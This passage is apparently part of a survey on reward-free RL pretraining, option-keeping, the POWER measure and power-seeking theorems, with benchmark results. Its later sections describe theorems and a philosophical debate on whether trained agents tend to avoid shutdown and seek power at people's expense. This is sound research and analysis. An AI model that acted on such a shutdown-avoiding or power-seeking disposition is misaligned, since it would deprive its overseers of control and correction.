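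The team's results let us roughly separate the effect of exploration from that of the world model. All the pretrained agents in this table explored with a disagreement reward, implemented as Plan2Explore in the last cell.

| | No pretraining | Pretraining with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Without a world model | 17.7% | 39.0% |
| With a world model | 28.2% | 76.6% |

A world model alone added about 10 points and pretraining alone about 21. Together they added 59, nearly twice the sum of the separate gains. Rajeswar and colleagues explain this by noting that a world model learns the environment's dynamics, which stay the same when the task begins. Without a world model, they argue, everything the agent learns in pretraining depends on an intrinsic reward that disappears at that point.

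Three further changes account for the remaining 17 points:

1. Task-aware fine-tuning, which keeps only the parts of the pretrained agent likely to suit the task, raised the score to 83.1%.
2. A planner raised it to 88.9%. Before each action, the planner imagines hundreds of short action sequences, keeps the most promising and refines them over 12 rounds.
3. A different exploration reward raised it to 93.6%. This reward, called LBS, measures how much a new observation changes the world model's estimate of the current state.

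So changing the exploration reward made the smallest difference of the three, at under 5 points.

Rajeswar and colleagues also used different reference agents, which had a world model and trained on one task for 2 million steps. But the raw returns would average about 95% of the original reference agents' returns, so this change doesn't explain the improvement. The weakest scores were for running, at 82% for the walker and 71% for the quadruped.

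### Which parts of the agent helped

Rajeswar and colleagues also tested transferring different parts of the pretrained agent. They did this for every exploration method in their study and averaged the results.

Carrying over the world model helped most. Carrying over the critic, the network that estimates future reward, consistently made results worse because the critic had learned to predict intrinsic reward. Carrying over the policy helped the walker slightly and the quadruped a great deal, but harmed the arm.

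The arm earns a reward only near its target, but exploration policies tended to move it far from its starting position, and targets were less common there. A random policy stayed closer to the start and found targets more easily. When the researchers shrank the rewarded area, the pretrained policy fell further behind. Giving agents the reward function during pretraining helped the arm but made little difference to the legged robots. The arm's difficulty was therefore largely in finding the reward.

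For the same reason, task-aware fine-tuning discards the arm's policy and keeps those of the legged robots. This requires the designer to know how sparse the new task's rewards are, a small amount of information about a task assumed to be unknown.

On the quadruped, the policy may have helped because it had already learned to stand and move. Standing is a task in itself and a prerequisite for walking, so a useful gait explains the gain without any preference for keeping options open. But standing can also be described as keeping options open, since a robot on its feet can go on to walk, run or jump. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such a preference contributed to the gain.

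The world model was still incomplete when the task arrived, and the agent needed the adaptation phase to correct it in places that mattered. In a separate test, the agent received the reward function and planned with its pretrained model, without further training. It did better than an agent trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, but its performance was generally weak.

The team also changed the robots between the two phases by altering the length of their legs, delaying their actions and adding noise. When the changes were mild or moderate, the pretrained agent did better after 100,000 steps on the altered quadruped than an agent trained from scratch for a million steps. These tests matter because URLB's environments are almost identical in the two phases, and Rajeswar and colleagues acknowledge that this favours methods that learn a model.

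### Testing the data alone

The ExORL experiments of Yarats and colleagues isolate the contribution of data, because the agent that learns the task trains on the explorer's data but does not reuse its policy.

The researchers collected records with the eight URLB methods and with random actions, then trained policies on them with five algorithms. Three of these, CRR, CQL and TD3+BC, are designed for learning from fixed records. They keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because an agent that can't try new actions may greatly overestimate the value of ones missing from the records. The fourth imitates the recorded actions. The fifth, TD3, is an ordinary learning algorithm without this protection.

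Surprisingly, plain TD3 usually did best. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data leaves fewer untried actions whose values the algorithm could misestimate, and lets it combine parts of different episodes into new behaviour. TD3+BC, which guards against such errors, did better than plain TD3 on data from an agent trained with a single task reward.

Across all four walker tasks, exploratory data from Proto-RL gave results 106% better on average than data from the agent rewarded only for standing.

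Rewarding one agent for both a task and novelty was less reliable. Data from an agent rewarded for standing and novelty was good enough for learning to walk, but data from a half-cheetah rewarded for running and novelty was poor for learning to run backwards, which takes the robot to quite different states. Mixing separate datasets worked better. With a quarter of the records from reward-free exploration and the rest from a task-rewarded agent, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with exploratory data alone.

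Results generally improved as the dataset grew from 100,000 recorded steps to 10 million. Among the collection methods, DIAYN did best with small datasets and ICM with large ones. For the arm, random actions beat every exploration method, again because the exploration methods spent too much time outside the area where rewards could be found. Broad exploration can therefore waste effort when useful outcomes are close to the starting point.

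Researchers still use these datasets. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests zero-shot methods on 16 tasks with data from RND, APT, APS and Proto-RL. Zheng and colleagues' simplified forward-backward method matched or beat earlier methods in 5 of 10 domains, but they point out that previous papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. Rankings on such tests therefore need some caution.

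### Practice at adapting

The methods above give an agent knowledge or behaviour in advance. ULEE, introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, January 2026), instead trains an agent to get better at working out a new task. It uses small grid worlds from XLand-MiniGrid, each with four or six rooms, and the agent sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. Objects may change when the agent picks them up or puts them next to each other, and the rules for these changes differ between worlds.

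During pretraining, the agent gets no task reward from the environment. The program sets goals for it as follows:

1. A goal-search policy explores a new grid for two episodes and proposes some of the states it visits as goals. Its reward is higher for goals that it expects the main policy to find difficult.
2. A separate network predicts how often the main policy would still fail at each goal after some practice.
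3. The program picks a goal at random from those with a predicted failure rate between 10% and 90%.
4. The main policy tries to reach the goal over about 20 episodes or more. Nobody tells it what the goal is, but it remembers its recent observations, actions and rewards.

The third step keeps the agent from spending time on trivial or impossible goals. Judging difficulty after practice, instead of on the first attempt, became more useful as the worlds grew harder.

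Pappalardo then tested the agent on tasks it had never seen. Within 20 episodes, it reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or an agent pretrained with DIAYN. It also improved from one episode to the next without any change to its weights, and by the thirtieth its average return was up to three times its initial level. In two of the three sets of worlds, however, the agent earned nothing on 60% of the tasks.

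With longer training, on a fixed set of 2,048 new tasks, agents that started from ULEE still did better than agents trained from scratch for budgets of up to a billion steps. DIAYN gave only a slight, short-lived head start in some worlds. In the two harder sets of worlds, at least 40% of the tasks remained unsolved without ULEE, and no method solved 80%. Pretraining took 5 billion steps, plus another 25% for the goal-search policy. Like URLB, the comparison doesn't count these steps.

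The results also depended a lot on what the designers allowed as a goal. In one version, a goal specified how many objects of each kind should be on the grid, and in another, it specified the agent's position and the exact layout. The table shows average returns on some classic grid tasks after 20 episodes of adaptation.

| Task | Random | DIAYN, counts | DIAYN, layout | ULEE, counts | ULEE, layout |
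|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Goals based on counts lead the agent to practise changing objects, which probably explains why they worked so well for locked doors. Layout goals include the agent's position and seem to have been better practice for crossing an empty room, although results for that task varied widely between runs. The agent didn't know its future task in either version, but the designers' choice of goals made some kinds of task much easier to learn.

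### Wider coverage and better skills

Recent results on URLB also weaken the link between coverage and faster learning. The method in *SEMDICE* (2025) achieved the highest state entropy, meaning the most even coverage, on all three bodies. It adapted faster than other methods that reward entropy or prediction error, but more slowly than CIC, a skill method developed after the original benchmark. Skill methods therefore no longer lag as they did in 2021.

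GenDa, a July 2026 method from Park and colleagues, has some of the strongest recent results for skills. After pretraining, the team froze the skills and trained a controller to choose among them. In the experiments with state coordinates, the controller had only 20,000 steps to learn. The table gives success rates for a simulated humanoid, averaged over four runs.

| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
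|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start, random goal | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Random start, random goal | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Easier maze | 34% | 19% | 78% |
| Harder maze | 1% | 0% | 41% |

GenDa's skills ignore most information about absolute position, and its advantage was largest when the robot started somewhere new. On a quadruped, a version that kept this information covered a wide area in pretraining but did badly from random starting points, so the improvement came from making each skill reusable from different starting points.

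GenDa also succeeded in 35–56% of attempts on four tasks for a simulated dog, while METRA and CSF almost never did. But on the quadruped with its usual start, METRA did slightly better than GenDa, at 81% against 78%. Because these comparisons include only pretrained agents, they can't show how much time pretraining saved.

### Mistakes that a reset erases

All these gains have explanations other than option-keeping: better features, more varied data, a useful gait, a model of the dynamics or practice at adapting. The benchmarks could also have rewarded option-keeping if their tasks had penalized agents for closing off options too early.

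An agent in URLB loses little by wasting its first episode. The task reward is available from the first step of the fine-tuning phase, and the environment resets after each episode. For the walker, this phase lasts 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes, so an agent that wastes the first has 99 left. URLB measures performance only at the end of the phase, so the wasted episode doesn't count towards the score. In ExORL, the new agent has the relabelled rewards before it takes any action.

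In the trap-and-hub world, a reset can hide how much the first move matters. Suppose an agent knows the way to all five resting places but learns which one is rewarded only after that move. Without a reset, it succeeds 80% of the time after going right and 20% after going left. Resetting it after it learns which place is rewarded would raise both figures to 100%.

ULEE's harder worlds come closer to such a test. The agent doesn't know its goal, and some rules lead to dead ends, for instance by using up an object it needs. A dead end can delay reward during training, and with Pappalardo's discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 256 steps later (a full episode) is worth only about 8% as much. But the next episode starts from exactly the same state, so a dead end also gives the agent information it can use straight away. Pappalardo measured goals reached and returns, which don't show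 whether the agent learned to avoid dead ends before it knew its goal.

Survival games raise a similar issue, because a dead agent can't achieve anything else in that episode. In *CODE-SHARP* (2026), agents play *Craftax-Classic*, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. They practise skills for 100 million steps without a set goal, then train for another 200 million on the skills needed to mine diamonds. The experimenters choose those skills at the start of the second phase, so the agent again doesn't have to preserve its options while it waits for a task.

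Shaik and Venkataraman (September 2026) argue in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that existing benchmarks don't deliberately vary how reversible mistakes are. Their benchmark has a setting from 0 to 1 that makes mistakes harder to undo. In one task, a robot arm moves objects around a table, and raising the setting brings the goals closer to the edge. Agents trained without resets left the object out of reach in 10% of test runs at the low end of the setting and 95% at the high end, while agents trained with resets never did. Adding a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach reduced the rate for agents trained without resets to zero.

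Resets matter so much because even a small chance of a permanent mistake adds up over many steps. An agent with a 0.1% chance per step of making one has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps, but only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of avoiding it for 10,000. Resetting every 1,000 steps undoes any such mistake. However, agents in this benchmark know their task reward throughout. Keeping an object on the table is part of doing that task well, so the results are weak evidence about agents that don't yet know their task.

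Simply removing resets from reward-free pretraining wouldn't produce a fair test either. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo the choice. No method can therefore guarantee a good result without some further source of information.

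Pretraining with resets could supply that information by letting the agent safely learn which moves are permanent. The agent could then face a single run without a reset and learn the task reward only after its first permanent choice. None of these benchmarks includes such a task.

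## Averaging over many rewards and the value of open options

Suppose an agent must make a permanent first move before it learns its task. Even without a benchmark that tests this, we can work out which move would score best on average. For the state each move leads to, we calculate how well the agent could do on each task it might face, then average over the tasks.

### The best return, averaged over rewards

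Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call this average the POWER of a state:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over rewards R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the highest return the agent could get from s if its task reward were R, including the reward in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the discounted total into a reward per step.

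Suppose each state in the trap-and-hub world has its own reward, an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the trap, the agent collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. At the hub, it can rest in any of four places and picks the one with the highest reward. The highest of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1), so the hub's POWER is 4/5.

| Place | Resting places within reach | POWER |
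|---|---|---|
| Trap | 1 | 1/2 |
| Room A, B or C | 1 | 1/2 |
| Hub | 4 | 4/5 |
| Start | 5 | Approaches 5/6 as γ approaches 1 |

These values depend on the assumed rewards. If every task gave reward only in the trap, the trap would have more POWER than the hub. POWER is also an average over tasks, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues' result about the best starting point concerns the worst task.

Open options matter little where moves are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A far-sighted agent that can undo any move in one step therefore has almost no reason to prefer a state to its neighbour for the options it offers.

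### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Empowerment is also higher at the hub than at the trap, 2 bits against 0, but it grows faster than POWER as rooms are added. With 99 rooms instead of three, the hub's empowerment rises to 6.6 bits. Its POWER rises only from 0.8 to 0.99, because the best of four random rewards is already close to the maximum.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe cases where empowerment doesn't reflect a difference that affects the return. Two small buildings give a similar case. In each, the agent walks through one of two corridors and then settles in one of two rooms. In the first building, each corridor leads only to its own room, while in the second, both corridors lead to both rooms. In both buildings, there are exactly two places the agent could be after any positive number of steps from the entrance, so its empowerment there is 1 bit at every horizon.

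But if a task gives rewards in the left corridor and the right room, the agent can collect both only in the second building. With independent random rewards and no discounting, the best route through one corridor and one room gives an average total reward of 1.33 in the second building and 1.23 in the first. POWER reflects this difference because it adds up rewards along the whole route, while empowerment depends only on where the agent is after a fixed number of steps.

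Empowerment can also fail to converge as the horizon grows, whereas POWER always converges as γ approaches 1. For one state in the appendix, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Turner and colleagues suggest that a version of empowerment based on whole paths might handle these cases.

### What "most reward functions" means

The paper's best-known claim is that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" refers to a count of the permutations of any given reward function, which are all the ways of reassigning its values to the states. Each permutation is counted toward the first move that earns more under it.

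Our original reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the others, so it has six versions, one for each state. Going right is better in the four versions that put the reward at the hub or in a room, and going left is better in the one version that puts it in the trap. The two moves tie in the sixth version, which puts the reward at the start, because the agent never returns there.

The theorem guarantees only that right never loses such a vote, so a tie is possible. The vote is tied, for example, over the six rewards that are 1 everywhere except in one place. Going right is better if that place is the trap, and going left is better if it is the hub, because an agent going right loses a step's reward as it passes through the hub. The two moves are equally good under the other four rewards.

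The proof depends on a symmetry between the two moves. After going left, the agent can only stay in the trap. After going right, it can stay at the hub or go on to a room. If we swap the names "trap" and "hub", the only path on the left becomes one of the four paths on the right. Whenever a reward favours left, exchanging the trap's and hub's values gives a reward that favours right, so left can't be favoured by more rewards than right.

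In this world, the agent also can't return to the start after going left, and it can't reach any of the other places without first going left or right. Under these conditions, the theorem applies at every discount factor.

A small change to the world can break the symmetry. If the agent couldn't stay at the hub, every path on the right would include one step there before the agent settled in a room, while the path on the left would reach the trap at once. Renaming places can't remove that extra step. Turner and colleagues have another theorem for such cases. It covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, and it compares only the places where the agent can end up.

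That theorem implies that, whichever place you name, including the hub, such an agent doesn't settle there under most rewards. In the original example, four of the five possible tasks require the agent to rest somewhere other than the hub. An agent that knows its reward usually passes through the hub on its way to a room and has no reason to wait there.

A move to a state with higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3, and moving to the lower-POWER state is optimal for two thirds of random rewards. For those rewards, going through the state with more options would only delay an agent that already knows its goal.

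### When the agent learns its task

Whether open options help therefore depends on when the agent learns the reward. In the earlier task, exactly one of the five resting places pays 1, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. The table shows how often an agent that knows the world perfectly ends up there.

| When the agent learns the task | Best first move | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
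| Before its first move | Right in four tasks out of five, left in the fifth | 100% |
| After its first move | Right | 80%, against 20% for left |
| Never | Either | 20% |

An agent that learns the task before it moves goes right 80% of the time because four of the five possible reward locations are on the right. It isn't trying to keep its options open, and it enters the trap when the reward is there. An observer who counted only how often it went right could easily mistake this for a habit.

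An agent that learns what its task is only after its first move always goes right, even when the reward later turns out to be in the trap. It goes right because that earns more task reward on average, and it receives no bonus for having options.

If the agent never learns the task, the options at the hub have no value to it, because it has to choose a room blindly and each room is as likely to give a reward as the trap is.

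The difference comes from the order of two operations, averaging over rewards and choosing the best policy:

average of the best returns = average over R of [max over π of J(π, R)]

best average return = max over π of [average over R of J(π, R)]

J(π, R) is the return of policy π under reward R, which here is the chance of ending in the right place. In the first line, the agent sees R before choosing a policy, while in the second it commits to one policy for all rewards. From the hub, the average of the best returns is 4/5 and the best average return is 1/5. From the trap, both are 1/5. The value of learning the reward is the difference between the two quantities, which is 3/5 at the hub and 0 in the trap.

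POWER averages the best possible return from a state over reward functions, so it measures the state's value to an agent that will know its reward function when it reaches that state. Ji and colleagues' guarantee for empowerment relies on the same assumption.

Between "late" and "never" is the case where nobody announces the task but the agent observes its own rewards. If it goes right and the hub gives a reward, it stays. If the hub gives none, it moves on and picks a room. It ends in the correct place 40% of the time, compared with 20% for going left. Options can therefore be useful without any announcement, provided the agent can learn about the task from its own rewards while it can still change course.

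Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analysed the late case in general. Their examples include an Uber driver without a passenger, who may wait where many likely customers are close by, and an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders. If the agent learns its reward at step t, its expected reward per step is

(1 − γ) × average of [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + average of γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)

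R̄ is the average reward function, so the first part is the reward the agent expects to collect before it knows the task. The second part is what it can collect once it knows the task. In our example, with t = 1 and γ = 0.9, going right gives 0.018 + 0.648 = 0.67 and going left gives 0.018 + 0.162 = 0.18. The first part is the same for both moves, so the better move is the one that leads to higher POWER.

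If t is 0, the agent knows its task from the start. As t grows without limit, POWER stops mattering and only the average reward counts. If the average reward is the same everywhere, the agent should aim to be in a state with high POWER by the time it learns its task, and the sooner it learns, the more that POWER is worth.

Often nobody knows exactly when the task will arrive. If it arrives with a fixed probability p at each step, the best behaviour beforehand is the same as that of an ordinary agent with discount factor (1 − p)γ and the reward

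R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × average over R of V*_R(s)

The last term resembles the bonus for future tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli note that this earlier proposal is roughly a special case of their result. But here the term follows from the task reward, so an agent that faces late-arriving tasks has a reason to act as if it had such a bonus, even if its designers never add one.

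The model assumes that the agent can't influence when it learns the reward or get any information about it beforehand. The agent in the 40% case violates that assumption because it gathers evidence by resting at the hub.

### A trap that usually pays

An agent that learns the task only after its first move may still do better by entering the trap than by going to the hub. Suppose the trap holds the reward in 60% of tasks and each of the other four places holds it in 10%. The agent then succeeds 60% of the time if it goes left into the trap and 40% if it goes right to the hub, so it should go left, even though it gives up every other option.

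If we calculate POWER from the actual tasks, it correctly ranks the trap (0.6) above the hub (0.4). If we calculate it from independent random rewards, it still ranks the hub higher, as does empowerment. In this world, going right is better for an agent that learns its task late only if the trap gives reward in fewer than half of the tasks.

Counting permutations is equally misleading. If the 60% is at any of the other four places instead of the trap, going right succeeds 90% of the time. Four of the five arrangements therefore favour going right, but the agent faces the arrangement with the 60% at the trap, which doesn't.

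This is consistent with the definition of option-keeping, which applies only when other things are equal. But it means an agent trained on such tasks could learn to enter traps whenever it saw them, for the same reason that an agent trained on evenly spread tasks could learn to avoid them.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

All these calculations assume that the agent acts perfectly, but a real agent may not know how to use its options. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going left leads to two easily reached final states. Going right leads to three, but reaching two of those requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. An agent that hasn't found these actions can reach more final states by going left. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward. In this example, with rewards drawn uniformly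 between 0 and 1, the starting state is worth 1/2 to an agent that acts at random, 3/4 to one that can reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 to one that can reach all five. Reward-free pretraining can therefore increase the value of open options by teaching an agent how to use them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the voting result holds if the training process is retargetable, even if the agent doesn't behave optimally. A process is retargetable if a designer can change which outcome the agent brings about by swapping rewards. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose the ghost has a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, so the player chooses to die. Swapping the ghost's value with that of either fruit makes the player survive. For every assignment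 of values that leads to death, there are two that lead to survival.

A process that always produces the same behaviour isn't retargetable. For example, DQN never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, however much reward the game gives for items elsewhere. Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising places and returns to them, can find those items, so changing their rewards changes where the agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, though their analysis of the game is only partly formal.

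Retargetability concerns all the rewards a designer might choose, but a trained agent was trained on particular ones. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for this by considering every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit the agent's behaviour equally well. If designers later move the coin, an agent whose goal is to reach the end ignores it.

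Suppose such an agent arrives in a new state, where one action shuts it down permanently and others lead to places it can visit again and again. The argument has three steps:

1. Training says nothing about the rewards of places the agent has never seen, so we can swap those rewards and still have a goal that fits the training.
2. If the agent's goal makes shutdown optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of the repeatable places. It pays only once, while they could pay many times.
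3. Exchanging its reward with that of a repeatable place therefore produces a goal that makes shutdown a mistake.

With n repeatable places, each goal for which shutdown is better corresponds to n different goals for which avoiding it is better. Ignoring ties, avoiding shutdown is therefore better for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals. If we treat the trap as a shutdown that gives reward once, and γ is above 1/2, the hub and the three rooms all count as repeatable places. Then n = 4, and going right is better for at least four fifths of the goals.

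The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, and that goal must be a random draw from the compatible set. States and actions must be finite, rewards can't be negative, and γ must be high. The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any state it saw in training.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that values are assigned to unseen places at random. A neural network that has learned that several dead ends are worthless will probably assign a low value to a new dead end that looks similar, and an agent that often found its reward in dead ends might be drawn to a new one. Neither pattern is random. Krakovna and Kramar list random assignment among the assumptions they would like others to relax or test.

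Their agent also already has its goal when it reaches the new state, so in the earlier table's terms, it learns the task before its first move. It avoids shutdown because most compatible goals give more reward elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't show that it has learned to wait while its task is uncertain.

### The dispute over power-seeking

Researchers worked on these theorems largely because they worried that if power helps with almost any goal, capable AI agents might seek it at people's expense. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2024) argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems don't support the worry. Tarsney (2025) replied with a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Thorstad (2026) has since restated the case against the theorem of Turner and colleagues as three objections in *Instrumental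 convergence and power-seeking*.

One objection is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which are very different from disempowering humanity. An agent might benefit from having more options and still not take them from anyone. Similarly, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

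Tarsney's paper offers a partial answer. Power, meaning the ability to bring about many outcomes, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept whatever another suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power limits another's. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens, so Thorstad's objection still applies to the argument for catastrophe. It has little bearing on whether agents learn to keep their options open, since doing so could be harmless.

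Thorstad next objects that designers could easily get around the theorem. They could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Defenders could accept that the danger has this simple solution. They could instead answer that a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, but then they could no longer draw conclusions from counting states.

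We can put numbers on this by replacing the trap with a sealed building of 100 connected rooms. If each room has its own independent reward, the building's POWER is 0.99 and the hub's is 0.8. If all 100 rooms always have the same reward, the best room is no better than any other, and the building's POWER is 1/2, as the trap's was. POWER can therefore handle Dreamland, but only if we know which states tend to have similar rewards. Thorstad is therefore right that the structure of the environment alone doesn't settle the matter.

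Tarsney's approach provides another answer, because part of it doesn't depend on counting. It compares the lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Tarsney then asks what a "random agent" would do if it maximised expected utility and its goals came from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no goals, except that the agent almost surely cares about something. The table shows what this agent does under each of four senses in which one position can offer more power than another.

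| The more powerful position's lotteries | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Include all of the other's, and more | More than half the time |
| Extend beyond the other's in every direction | Almost always |
| Include all of the other's, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Extend beyond the other's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

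Staying outside Dreamland with the ability to enter later is better than entering now by the test in the top row, however many states Dreamland has. Surviving is usually better than dying by the same test, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died.

But we can't use this test to rank the hub above the trap, because an agent that goes right can no longer reach the trap. To use it, we would have to add a door from the hub to the trap. Without that door, we need to relabel outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. Tarsney's general result then guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to go right as left.

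The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if power means the ability to get what one wants, the claim that power is useful is true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that agents may accept costs or risks to gain power. In our example, suppose going right carried a risk of a breakdown that left the agent with nothing. An agent that learns its task after the first move should still go right as long as the risk is below 75%.

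Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose, because which position is more powerful can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are five outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other four. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 0.86 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.25 from the first and 0.43 from the second.

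Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting how agents behave when they have a real chance of near-total power, which is attractive whatever their goal. It may be of little use for prediction in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. Thorstad's bank example applies even to near-total power, since an agent may have values that count against seizing it. Tarsney accepts that an agent may have such values but argues that, if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion to it.

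Thorstad's last objection challenges that appeal to ignorance. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with those values shuffled tells us little about how it will act. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add many other crimes against her to the list of options, most ways of shuffling these preferences would favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, training shapes an agent's values, and it may have no realistic way of producing most of the shuffled versions.

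Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly addresses this by shuffling only the rewards that training leaves undetermined, but it still assumes that the agent's values for unseen places are random. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real agents will be random or close to it. Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point. In the example of the trap that gives a reward in 60% of tasks, going right is better under most permutations, even though going left is better for the agent's actual tasks.

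The objection is weaker against ordinary multitask reward. When an agent trains on tasks that give reward in the trap, at the hub and in each of the rooms, the permutations are its actual training tasks rather than imagined alternatives to its goal. If it has to move before it can tell the tasks apart, their frequencies determine how much reward each first move brings on average.

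## What agents learn from ordinary task rewards alone

In theory, an agent trained on ordinary multitask reward should learn to go right in the trap-and-hub world if its tasks are evenly spread and it has to move before it can tell them apart. Experiments can show whether trained agents do anything similar, but several habits could make an agent go right.

Ordinary task rewards can teach an agent to gather information or avoid hazards, but neither is the same as option-keeping. The agent gathers information by passing through the hub, because finding out whether the hub gives a reward narrows down the hidden task. It learns to avoid the trap if it has been there, or in similar places, and earned less. An agent that gathers information has no reason to continue once it has identified its task, and an agent that avoids hazards has no reason to avoid a dead end that has never lowered its reward.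 An agent with the option-keeping habit would choose the move that leaves more outcomes within reach, even on an unfamiliar task where both moves give the same reward.

### Exploring because the task repeats

Evidence for information-gathering comes mainly from meta-reinforcement learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained an agent whose memory lasts longer than an episode:

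1. The program draws a task at random and doesn't tell the agent which one it is.
2. The agent, a neural network with a memory, plays several episodes of that task. At each step it receives the current observation, its last action and reward, and a signal if the episode has ended.
3. The memory carries over from one episode to the next, and the program clears it when a new task begins.
4. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

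The agent gets no bonus for exploring, but anything it learns in the first episode can raise its reward in later ones. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising total reward across the episodes therefore creates an implicit need to explore quickly.

Suppose one resting place in the trap-and-hub world gives a reward of 1 for ten episodes in a row, and the agent has to find it. Without memory of earlier episodes, the agent succeeds in at most 4 episodes out of 10 on average, by testing the hub and then guessing a room. With memory, it can rule out places one by one and succeeds in 8.8 episodes out of 10. It should go right first, because that tests the hub and a room in the same episode. If neither gives a reward, the trap is as good a guess for the second episode as either of the remaining rooms, because the reset lets the agent out again.

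Duan and colleagues first tested their method on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. The table compares the method's average total reward with those of a greedy strategy, which always picks the arm with the best results so far, and the Gittins index, a classic method that accounts for the value of learning more about each arm.

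| Test | Random | Greedy | Gittins index | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 choices | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 choices | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 choices | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

In the shortest test, the greedy strategy does as well as the Gittins index, so a high score there is weak evidence of exploration. In the two longer tests, the trained agent clearly beats the greedy strategy. It falls short of the Gittins index in the hardest test, but the same kind of network matched the index when the researchers trained it to imitate the index's choices. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the agent didn't learn it from reward.

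Duan and colleagues also used random worlds with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes in each world, the trained agent earned a reward of 156 on average, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed method. With 100 episodes, it earned 1,914, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed method. They think the agent did well with few episodes because it learned to stop exploring sooner.

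An agent cannot get stuck in a state in a bandit problem, and in the random worlds every action had some chance of leading to any state. These experiments therefore tested information-gathering in settings where no action could permanently remove an option.

Agents trained on task reward alone don't always learn to gather information. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that when rewards were sparse, the leading methods of the time either failed to learn or adapted poorly. The paper's solution added two exploration bonuses during training, so its agents no longer learned from task reward alone.

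### A language model trained to be greedy

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which exploration emerges without an exploration bonus: tasks that repeat, an agent with memory, and training that credits an action with rewards that arrive much later. They tested these conditions by removing them one at a time.

The agent was Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict the value of each action from recent actions, observations and rewards. At test time, it took the action with the highest predicted value. After every episode, the program switched to a new task with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average.

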